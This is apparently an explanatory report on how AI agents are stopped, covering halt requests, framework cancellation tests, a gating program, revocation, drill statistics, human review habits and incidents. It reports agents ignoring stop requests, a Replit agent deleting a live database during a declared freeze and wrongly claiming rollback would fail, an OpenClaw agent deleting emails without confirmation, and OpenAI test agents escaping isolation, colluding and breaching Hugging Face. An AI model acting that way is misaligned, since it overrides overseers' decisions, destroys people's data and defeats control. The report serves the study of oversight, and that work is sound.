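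One failure resembles the cases in which agents acknowledged a halt and kept going. A user asked for the difference between walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. Zou and colleagues conclude that the agent has to update both the page and its final answer to match the new request.

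The same is true of a withdrawn instruction to change a database. Suppose an employee tells the tidying agent to leave one office's records alone after it has selected them for merging. The agent can accept the correction in the conversation and still merge the records if it doesn't also clear the selection.

Repeated updates helped some models more than others. In a separate test that supplied the missing information in up to three messages, Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages and 42% with all three. DeepSeek V3.1 rose to 21% after two messages and gained nothing from the third. Each message added information the agent needed, so the gains aren't evidence that interrupting an agent by itself improves its work.

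### The pull towards finishing

Agents also tend to carry on when the work is already done and nobody has told them to stop. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers waited until a coding agent's fix had passed one of its own tests, then asked whether it would submit the fix now. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. It mostly ignored the question and ran another check, although the fix was already correct in 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued. The agent wasn't disobeying, since it had been asked a question rather than given an order, but the result shows that a short message can easily fail to interrupt a routine.

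Instructions given in advance can make agents more likely to stop when they should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop a multi-stage data analysis when something it depends on has failed. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 23% of such cases, and in 79% when its instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing wrongly would earn no credit. But Astra also began to stop when it should have continued, and its accuracy on sound analyses fell from 82% to 67%. Under the same instructions, 12 of the 13 agents tested still stopped correctly less than half the time.

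In these tests the agent had to work out that it should stop, which is harder than obeying a person who tells it to. Still, the change in Astra suggests that an operator could tell agents at the start that stopping on request counts as success. Munirathinam's proposed standard already has a similar rule that unfinished work is no reason to ignore a halt, but the agents in the trials were not told to follow that standard.

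A request to stop, like an instruction to plan, can lose its effect after the model has read and obeyed it. When a session grows too long, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary, which may leave the request out. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it to plan the reversal of a failed software release but not to carry it out. Two runs differed in how the agent's context preserved this restriction. Their first two steps were the same, and the agent's behaviour diverged only once the restriction was gone. The example illustrates how the problem arises but doesn't measure how often. An agent waiting under a typed halt could lose that instruction in the same way, unless the harness repeats it as OpenDev repeats its instructions.

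## Tests of stops enforced outside the model

Software can enforce a stop without the model's cooperation, but only if it controls everything the agent has started. Khan tested this in the six agent frameworks by building small programs on each. The programs called no model and recorded when actions took effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. A cancellation failed if an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

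### What continued in six frameworks

The table shows which failures Khan could produce in each framework.

| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | An action ran twice after resuming | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
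| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

Khan got the same results in at least three separate environments. These results are reliable for the versions tested, but they don't show how often an operator would run into each problem.

Every framework failed to cancel at least some tools. In Python, a tool can be written to hand back control whenever it waits for something, and the frameworks in which Khan tested such tools cancelled them cleanly. When the same tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that Python can't interrupt from outside, it kept going and took effect after the cancellation. In JavaScript, even tools that hand back control took effect after being cancelled. The person pressing stop usually can't tell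 which kind of tool is running.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. CrewAI reported timeouts accurately, but only after the late action had taken effect, so the timeout didn't work as a stop. OpenAI's SDK doesn't let developers set its timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, so they learn about the problem before relying on the timeout.

An approval pause stops a single action, and it can fail when the model proposes several at once. Suppose the tidying agent proposes deleting a customer's account, which needs approval, and emailing the customer to confirm the deletion. The framework pauses the deletion but sends the email. If the employee then rejects the deletion, the customer has already received a false message.

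Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval pause. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took effect before anyone could respond, so a faster employee couldn't have prevented them. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps took effect that early, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

### How often models trigger the failure

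Khan tested whether real models would trigger this failure by connecting four of them to LangGraph and giving them three tasks that tend to make models propose several calls at once. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model never proposed the calls together, so it had no failures.

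Khan designed the workflow with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. Whenever a model proposed the action alongside another call, the action went ahead. The 18% figure therefore measures how often these models group their calls on tasks that encourage it, and newer models may behave differently.

The problem was rarer on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Of the 71 groups of calls that included a consequential action, none also included a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 groups. When a task called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. Operators whose agents handle such tasks therefore have more reason to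 worry than the τ-bench results suggest.

### A gate in front of every action

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a program that runs separately from the framework. Each tool submits an action to SoundGate and performs it only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides, never releases a rejected action, releases each action only once, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. A worker thread that keeps running after a cancellation can finish its calculations, but if it then tries to send an email, SoundGate blocks it.

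SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. When Khan put the 1,200 live runs through it, no action took effect during the pause. Lookups that need no permission continue while an email waits for approval, because SoundGate does not freeze the whole agent.

A gate that refused everything would also have passed those tests, so Khan checked that SoundGate lets legitimate work through. In 20 customer-service episodes, each lasting well over 30 seconds, it released all 20 changes that the agent submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change. SoundGate can also save each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash doesn't erase a cancellation. This raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. These delays to ordinary actions don't include the time between a person pressing stop and SoundGate recording it, which depends on the system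 that carries the message.

Khan also tested what happens when SoundGate is unreachable. The tool refused to act if SoundGate had never started, and it refused the next action if Khan killed SoundGate partway through a session. After restarting from its saved record, SoundGate released new work but still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. In a version that ran on three cooperating servers, another server took over within 1.9 seconds of Khan killing the leader. Khan demonstrated this only once, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the takeover works.

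Like any halt, SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released. Developers must also connect every tool that can change something to it, because a tool they forget will act without permission. Khan addressed this by running the five Python frameworks in a restricted network where tools could reach only the gate, so a forgotten tool produced an error instead of sending anything. Changes to local files needed separate operating-system restrictions, which Khan tested on Linux.

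The results come from one researcher, who designed both the tests and the repair, SoundGate. A single reproducible failure is enough to show a gap in a framework's own controls, so the results are strong evidence that such gaps exist. They are weaker evidence that SoundGate would close the gaps in a company with hundreds of tools, where finding every tool takes most of the effort.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a similar design with four requirements. The control must run in a separate process, check each action before it runs on the only available path, refuse actions when it fails, and keep signed evidence outside the system it controls. The developers tested it against a program built to look for an escape. The controlled system was a self-improving world model rather than a language model calling ordinary tools, so the test is only indirect evidence about stopping tool-using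 agents.

### Ending the loop and its processes

A gate refuses actions but leaves the model running, whereas Munirathinam's interceptor ends the loop. It stopped all 120 runs with a halt notice, 20 with each of six models, and no agent took another action. The same models took 195 further actions when they were only asked to stop. The interceptor did not stop any of the 60 runs without a halt notice. The models came from four vendors and sometimes proposed several calls at once, so the test covered some variety in how models call tools.

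Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. The 120 runs therefore test whether the code works, not whether the six models have become more obedient. The interceptor covers only the loop it wraps, so a sub-agent in another harness would need its own.

The interceptor also has to wait for a tool result. If the agent has just started a ten-minute command, a notice attached to its output arrives when the command ends. The trials used a simulated task, so they don't measure this delay. The 60 runs without a halt used harmless tool output, so they don't test how often the interceptor would stop an agent because of a notice planted by an outsider.

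To stop a long command, the harness must end the processes the command started. ConnectOnion, a small agent framework, does this for shell commands in its hosted mode. According to ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026), the harness starts each command in its own process group. When someone presses stop, the harness signals the whole group to exit, waits briefly, and then kills any processes that remain.

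ConnectOnion's test starts a real process, records its ID, sends an interrupt and then checks that no process with that ID exists. This is a better test than reading the run's status. The test doesn't cover commands that a developer runs locally through a direct call, which still use the older method.

### Cancelling work on another system

When an agent hands a task to another company's server, the agent's harness can't end the processes there. It can send a cancellation through a shared protocol, such as MCP or Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to exchange tasks. Zhu and Wang explain that both protocols treat cancellation as cooperative, so neither guarantees that the work has stopped. In MCP, the task's recorded status eventually changes to show the cancellation, and in A2A, the server tries to cancel the task.

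Many servers couldn't meet a protocol requirement to stop every cancelled task. A server can usually discard a task it hasn't started, but an accepted task may already be saved in a queue, and a running task may have passed permissions to other programs. A nearly finished task may be making its final change when the cancellation arrives.

Khan found the same limit in Temporal, a system for running long jobs that can resume after a crash. Its stored record of completed steps prevented an action from running twice after a restart. But a job receives a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a periodic message reporting that it is still working. In Khan's test, a job that sent heartbeats stopped before its action took effect, while an otherwise identical job that sent none took effect after the cancellation had been reported to the caller. Developers can therefore make cancellation work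 much better by writing each long job to check for it.

A missing acknowledgement doesn't establish that the stop never arrived, since the acknowledgement itself may have been lost (Abak, 2026, *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*). That paper is one researcher's draft proposal to the internet's main standards body, not a standard. An operator who receives no reply should treat the job's state as unknown and check the system the job was changing.

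### Revoking one agent among several

Revoking one agent's access can stop it while others continue, if each agent has its own identity. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this with a group of agents attacking a server. The server offered a fake credential as bait, and any agent that used it lost its access automatically.

Three agents used the fake credential that the server had offered as bait. The server revoked each one's access the first time it did so and refused all 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access. The revocations came 39 to 59 seconds after the server offered the credential. Most of that time was presumably the agents' delay in using it, so the figures don't measure how fast a revocation takes effect.

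Some harmless outcomes in the experiment had causes other than the control. All 90 attempts to export data used an address that didn't exist, so they would have failed without the control. In another trial, the agents ran so slowly on a shared computer that they reached their time limit after about five turns each. Counting these as successful stops would overstate the control's effectiveness.

The server also revoked a legitimate agent's access. The agent had been given the correct key but found the fake one and used it instead. The enforcement worked as designed, but its trigger selected the wrong agent. An automatic stop therefore needs separate tests for whether it stops the right agent and whether that agent stays stopped.

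### When the controller is unreachable

SoundGate refuses actions when tools can't reach it, but a gateway that keeps its own copy of a permission may keep allowing them. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can guarantee that a revocation will reach a permanently isolated gateway. The gateway needs a preset rule for what to do when it receives no messages.

A heartbeat-renewed credential provides such a rule. The credential is valid for a short time, and a controller keeps renewing it. If the controller stops, on purpose or because it has failed, the credential expires. Zhu and Wang describe this as a way to limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller, but they did not measure how well it works. Like other kinds of revocation, expiry may not stop a job that a service has already accepted.

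The renewal period sets the delay. In the earlier example of 40 agents together starting 8 calls per second, credentials that last 60 seconds could allow 480 more calls after the final renewal. A shorter period would reduce that number, but a brief network problem could then stop every agent.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations instead, because a fast agent can do a lot before a credential expires. If each of the 40 agents could make at most five calls before needing a new credential, together they could make at most 200 calls after losing contact, though any one of those could still be a bulk deletion. The limit is particularly useful when agents pass permissions to other agents offline, because there is no clear way to send a revocation down such a chain immediately.

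An agent that was offline when a permission was revoked may also return still holding it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks every protected action against the current list of revocations just before the action takes effect. In this system, restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't restore its old permissions. The prototype passed tests that interrupted it at 16 points, but it did not verify who was making each request, which a real system would have to do.

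### How many stop drills are enough

A company can test its halt by running a drill, in which it starts some agents, presses stop and checks for later effects. Suppose the halt works in all n drills. If its true failure rate were p, and the drills were independent, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

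If a stop works in all n tests, a failure rate above about 3/n would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. This approximation, known as the rule of three, works well when n is above about 30.

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The interceptor's 120 successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. If the thirty repetitions that Joshi recommends for the riskiest phases of a stop all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that a halt fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 drills with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

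The count should include only drills that could have failed. In 985 of Khan's 1,200 runs through SoundGate, the action hadn't taken effect during the pause even without SoundGate, so SoundGate had nothing to prevent. The remaining 215 runs give a bound of 1.4%, compared with 0.25% for all 1,200. Similarly, a company that presses stop when its agents are idle learns almost nothing about how the stop affects calls in progress.

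The formula also assumes the drills are independent, but repeated runs of the same test usually aren't. A common correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Suppose a company runs 20 drills on each of six agents. If ρ is 0.1, the 120 drills count as about 41 independent ones, and the bound rises to 7%. If ρ is 1, meaning every drill on the same agent gives the same result, they count as only six, and the bound is 39%.

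Liu and colleagues ran 30 rounds of their revocation test on each of two sets of machines. Because the counts were identical every time, they didn't treat the 60 rounds as 60 random samples.

The experiment also shows that a large number of clean trials can be misleading, because trials on a healthy network can't reveal failures that occur only during a network fault. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls in each of the 30 rounds on the first set of machines, or 6,750 calls in total. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.04% on the failure rate. But when a network fault cut off half the gateways, almost half the calls went through.

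Varying the test can also expose faults that nobody thought to look for. While developing SoundGate, Khan ran random sequences of requests, approvals and cancellations and found that it could release the same action twice. This happened when a tool resubmitted an action that was waiting for approval but marked it as not needing approval, so repeating an ordinary approval thousands of times would not have revealed the fault. Khan fixed it and kept the sequence as a permanent test.

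A company planning 3,000 drills should therefore vary the conditions in which someone presses stop. Some drills could interrupt a long command, a queued job or a sub-agent, and others could run under heavy load, during a restart or with one gateway disconnected. In each drill, testers should check the database or mailbox for effects that occur after the stop, because the status display may be wrong. The company should report results separately for each condition, since an average could hide a condition in which the stop always fails.

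A test system could run 3,000 ten-second drills in a little over eight hours. Drills in which an employee has to notice a bad merge and decide to press the button take much longer, so fewer can be run and the employee's failure rate will be far less certain.

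## How people use plan approval and the stop button

A planning-only mode prevents harm only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the plan, and a stop button does so only if someone sees trouble and presses it. Researchers have studied how people review plans and approval prompts much more than how they use stop buttons.

### What people do with a plan

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode for an agent that builds spreadsheets in Microsoft Excel. The agent first asks questions about the task, then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which the person can edit. It can't change the workbook until the person clicks a button to execute the plan. Each of the 24 participants did one task with plan mode and a similar task with an ordinary agent that started editing immediately. Some made a personal budget and a schedule, and others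 used a dataset to choose a holiday and a film.

The finished workbooks were similar, and participants were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with plan mode, 23 without it). Plan mode took slightly longer, averaging 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8, but participants sent fewer messages correcting the result. They preferred plan mode on most questions about creativity and collaboration.

Participants stated more requirements in reply to the agent's questions than after reading its plans, an average of 4.1 each compared with 0.7. They answered 88 of the 99 questions. Fourteen of the 24 participants left the first plan unchanged. Only two ever edited a plan's steps directly, though 14 said they liked being able to.

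These results don't show whether plans helped people find wrong assumptions. The tasks were matters of taste and Kumar and colleagues planted no errors, so participants might have left a plan unchanged because it was good or because they hadn't read it closely. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature. They gave participants a fuller tutorial for plan mode than for the ordinary agent.

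In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to use an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three contained mistakes. Some participants could only edit the plan, some could only check and correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. The table covers those 63.

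| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust in the plans hardly varied, although the outcomes ranged from almost always right to always wrong. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it missed one of the exchanges every time. Nearly nine in ten participants still trusted that plan. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

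He et al. scored trust in the flawed credit card plan as an error, although the plan usually worked. Across all four groups, only 3% to 27% of participants judged the flawed plans correctly by this scoring, which makes participants' judgement look somewhat worse than it was. The currency plan is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust because it never worked without edits.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits turned failure into success in 10% to 13% of cases in the currency task, but also damaged plans that had been correct. In the alarm task, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. In the travel task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and checking its actions as it worked raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. He and colleagues conclude that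 involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but neither significantly changed the success rate across all six tasks.

### Approval by habit

Reviewing a plan usually takes one decision, while an agent that needs permission for every action may ask for hundreds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of prompts if only one in 50 proposed something wrong.

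By contrast, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people evidently don't approve plans as automatically as they approve commands. But someone who chooses plan mode probably wants to discuss the approach, and may reject a plan only because they wanted something different. The figure doesn't show how often users found a dangerous step.

A better test is whether people refuse a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

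Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may do better when a command could damage their own files. The decline over a session is consistent with testers approving by habit, but Anthropic doesn't report choosing the moment at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers.

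The article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The experiment is stronger evidence that auto mode is safer, because in the flagged sessions users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the classifier let through 17%. The advice makes sense if people review a few important actions more carefully than a long series of routine ones. The experiment with paid testers didn't examine this, because it hid the dangerous command among routine prompts.

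Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code on GitHub by 400 people, each of whom had done at least ten. The reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of reviews in the first half of their records and 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

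Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions weren't getting smaller either. The agents may have been getting better, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so this pattern doesn't settle the question.

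Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypass mode, which skips approval prompts, or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Bypass mode also weakens plan mode, which doesn't block edits in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available.

### Interrupting a running agent

Someone who no longer approves each action has to notice problems and interrupt the agent. The main figures on how often people do this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than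 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people can approve fewer steps and still supervise the agent. But experienced users may also give it harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped long before their 750th session.

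The interruption rate also doesn't show how often people failed to interrupt when they should have. A person who interrupts 9% of steps might catch every serious mistake or none of them. Many interruptions only correct or redirect one agent, which is a much smaller decision than halting every agent in a company.

These figures predate August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Users now see fewer prompts, so they depend more on their own attention to prevent mistakes that the classifier misses.

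The time a person takes to react can matter more than any delay in the software. If an employee needs one minute to notice a bad merge and press stop, the 40 agents in the earlier example start 480 calls in that minute. If their harnesses read the halt flag every ten seconds, they start at most 80 more after the employee presses stop.

### Does planning first make execution safe?

Planning first gives a person the chance to find a harmful step before the agent takes it. This makes execution safe only if the plan includes the harmful step, the person recognises it, and the agent then follows the plan.

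A plan can leave out the harmful part without anyone intending to hide it. Kumar and colleagues told their Excel agent to omit low-level details from its plans to make them easy to read. A similar plan for the customer database might include the step "merge duplicate records" but omit that the agent treats people with the same surname and postcode as duplicates. Including every such rule would make the plan longer and harder to review. A participant in He and colleagues' study already found the plans there "far, far too detailed".

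Most people may miss a flaw even when it is in the plan, as in the currency task. And a correct plan can still lead to the wrong result. He and colleagues examined 717 tasks in which the agent had a fully correct plan, and 235 of them (33%) went wrong. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Current models would make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, but a person can't find them by reading the plan, because they happen when the agent carries it out.

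People could also start approving plans out of habit. The 39% rejection rate suggests that this mostly hasn't happened in Claude Code, but the rate might fall at a company that required a plan for every small task. None of these studies tracked how people approved plans over weeks or months.

Still, review improved some results in the currency and travel tasks. In the Excel study, plan mode led participants to state more of their requirements before the agent changed anything. Review seems to help most when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as which customers' records must stay separate. It helps less when finding the mistake requires knowing how the agent will carry out each step.

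Developers could therefore show people a plan's effects as well as its steps. He et al. suggest displaying the agent's expected action beside each step. For the database, the display would list the pairs of records to be merged.

The Excel agent also let users run part of a plan first, and six of the 24 participants did so. An employee could approve five merges, check the results in a copy of the database, and then approve the rest. To keep approval from becoming a habit, Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, but they haven't tested whether this works.

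### Emergencies with real losses

None of these user studies put anyone in an emergency. He et al. paid participants a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result and simulated the bank payments. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study. The Excel participants could lose at most a few minutes' work.

Someone watching an agent delete their company's customer records might be far more alert than any of these participants were. They might also hesitate because stopping the agent could leave a database migration half done, or lose time working out which agent is responsible. The studies can't show which reaction is more likely, or how many people would press the right control.

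Researchers can't ethically let an agent destroy a company's data to test how quickly staff would stop it. A company could approximate that test by running unannounced drills on a copy of its systems, with the staff who would be on duty in a real emergency. It could record the time from the first harmful action to when someone presses stop, and count the drills in which nobody does. But staff who learn that it's a copy would no longer fear a real loss, and staff who expect drills may be unusually watchful. Real incidents, some of which people were slow to notice, provide evidence of how people respond when the losses are real, but only if someone reports them.

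## Incidents in which someone tried to stop an agent

Stopping an agent requires four steps to succeed. Someone or something must detect the problem, a person or a rule must decide to stop the agent, the order must reach whatever carries it out (delivery), and the order must then prevent further actions (enforcement). Any of these steps can fail in a real incident, but experiments mostly test delivery and enforcement because the experimenter has already decided when to send the stop.

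### Replit's code freeze

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing it and posting about the results. He had declared a "code and action freeze". During a freeze, nobody on a software team may change the working system, and the team can enforce this by locking the code. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions to the agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), they included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

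On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the project's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had given his order in advance and learned of the deletion afterwards, so he could not interrupt it.

It's unclear how long the agent had obeyed the freeze. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" may overstate the status of a quickly built trial project. Without the prompts, outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze or whether the instruction was still in the model's context when it deleted the data.

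When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model will produce an explanation whenever someone asks for one. The agent also told him that a rollback would not work, but Fortune reports that he was able to recover the data. Replit's guide for new users already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. After a failed stop, an operator should therefore check the system instead of asking the agent what can be repaired.

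Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. The most important was to separate development databases from production databases, which the company began rolling out that weekend. The agent now builds and tests against the development database, so a similar mistake during development should destroy only test data. As long as the agent has no other route to the live data, this protection doesn't depend on anyone declaring a freeze or the model obeying one.

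Masad also promised a "planning/chat-only mode". Replit released Plan mode about two months later, in September 2025, according to AlternativeTo's *Replit launches Plan Mode for AI-assisted planning without code changes*.

Replit's documentation in the summer of 2026 was less clear about what users get. Its *Plan Mode* page describes planning without changes to code or data. On another page, Replit says that the agent often proposes a plan "without a separate mode" and that the command `/plan` is an optional shortcut. It tells users to state explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. If the second page describes the product a user has, that user is relying on an instruction, as Lemkin did. Users could check by asking for a plan only and then telling the agent to edit a harmless file.

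### OpenClaw and the deleted email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini with access to her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails without asking. Yue was following along on her phone and messaged it to stop. It kept deleting emails until she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

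News outlets including PC Gamer reported the case, but they relied on Yue's own posts and did not independently examine the agent's logs. Her account is still credible because she saw the events herself, the story embarrassed her, and she posted screenshots. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced her post on his blog (Willison, 2026). In the screenshots he describes, the agent announces a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than February 15 that isn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 PM, Yue asks it what it is doing.

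The size of the loss is less certain. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds. It's also unclear how long the deletions continued after her first message.

The messages may have failed for either of two reasons. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current turn, so the model didn't receive them in time to stop. In that case, passing on new messages between tool calls would have fixed the problem. Or the model may have received the messages and continued anyway, as some models did in Munirathinam's trials. Faster delivery wouldn't have helped then, and Yue would have needed a control on her phone that ended the program. The agent's log could show which happened if it recorded when each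 message entered the model's context.

The stop that worked was also out of reach when she needed it. Industrial emergency stops must be available at all times, and an agent supervised by phone needs an enforced stop that works from the phone.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. That gave Yue reason to trust the agent, but no evidence that a stop would work.

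### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

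The timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the July 12 and 13 entries, which come from Wijk and colleagues. All times are UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in a training run without internet access tries to get it and fails |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
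| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to an internal server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
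| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to new activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and blocks new ExploitGym runs |
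| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the breach. The staff who investigated the alert on June 27 traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

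The enforced stop on July 5 ended the agents' use of that server, but it lasted only until OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days later. Staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating or why this mattered. Within about a day, agents were online again. Whoever lifts a stop needs to know what the agents were doing before it, and OpenAI's leaders knew only part of this.

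On July 12, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and they hadn't been discussing when their budgets would run out. OpenAI didn't yet know of the attack, so it didn't knowingly end it, and July 12 shouldn't count as a successful emergency stop. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so Hugging Face's response doesn't explain the whole fall.

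Withdrawing access seems to have worked on the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues quote three that noticed the change. One considered getting a new access token but decided to wait, another waited for the service to recover, and the third planned to tell the other agents that the credential no longer worked. Other locked-out agents may have responded differently.

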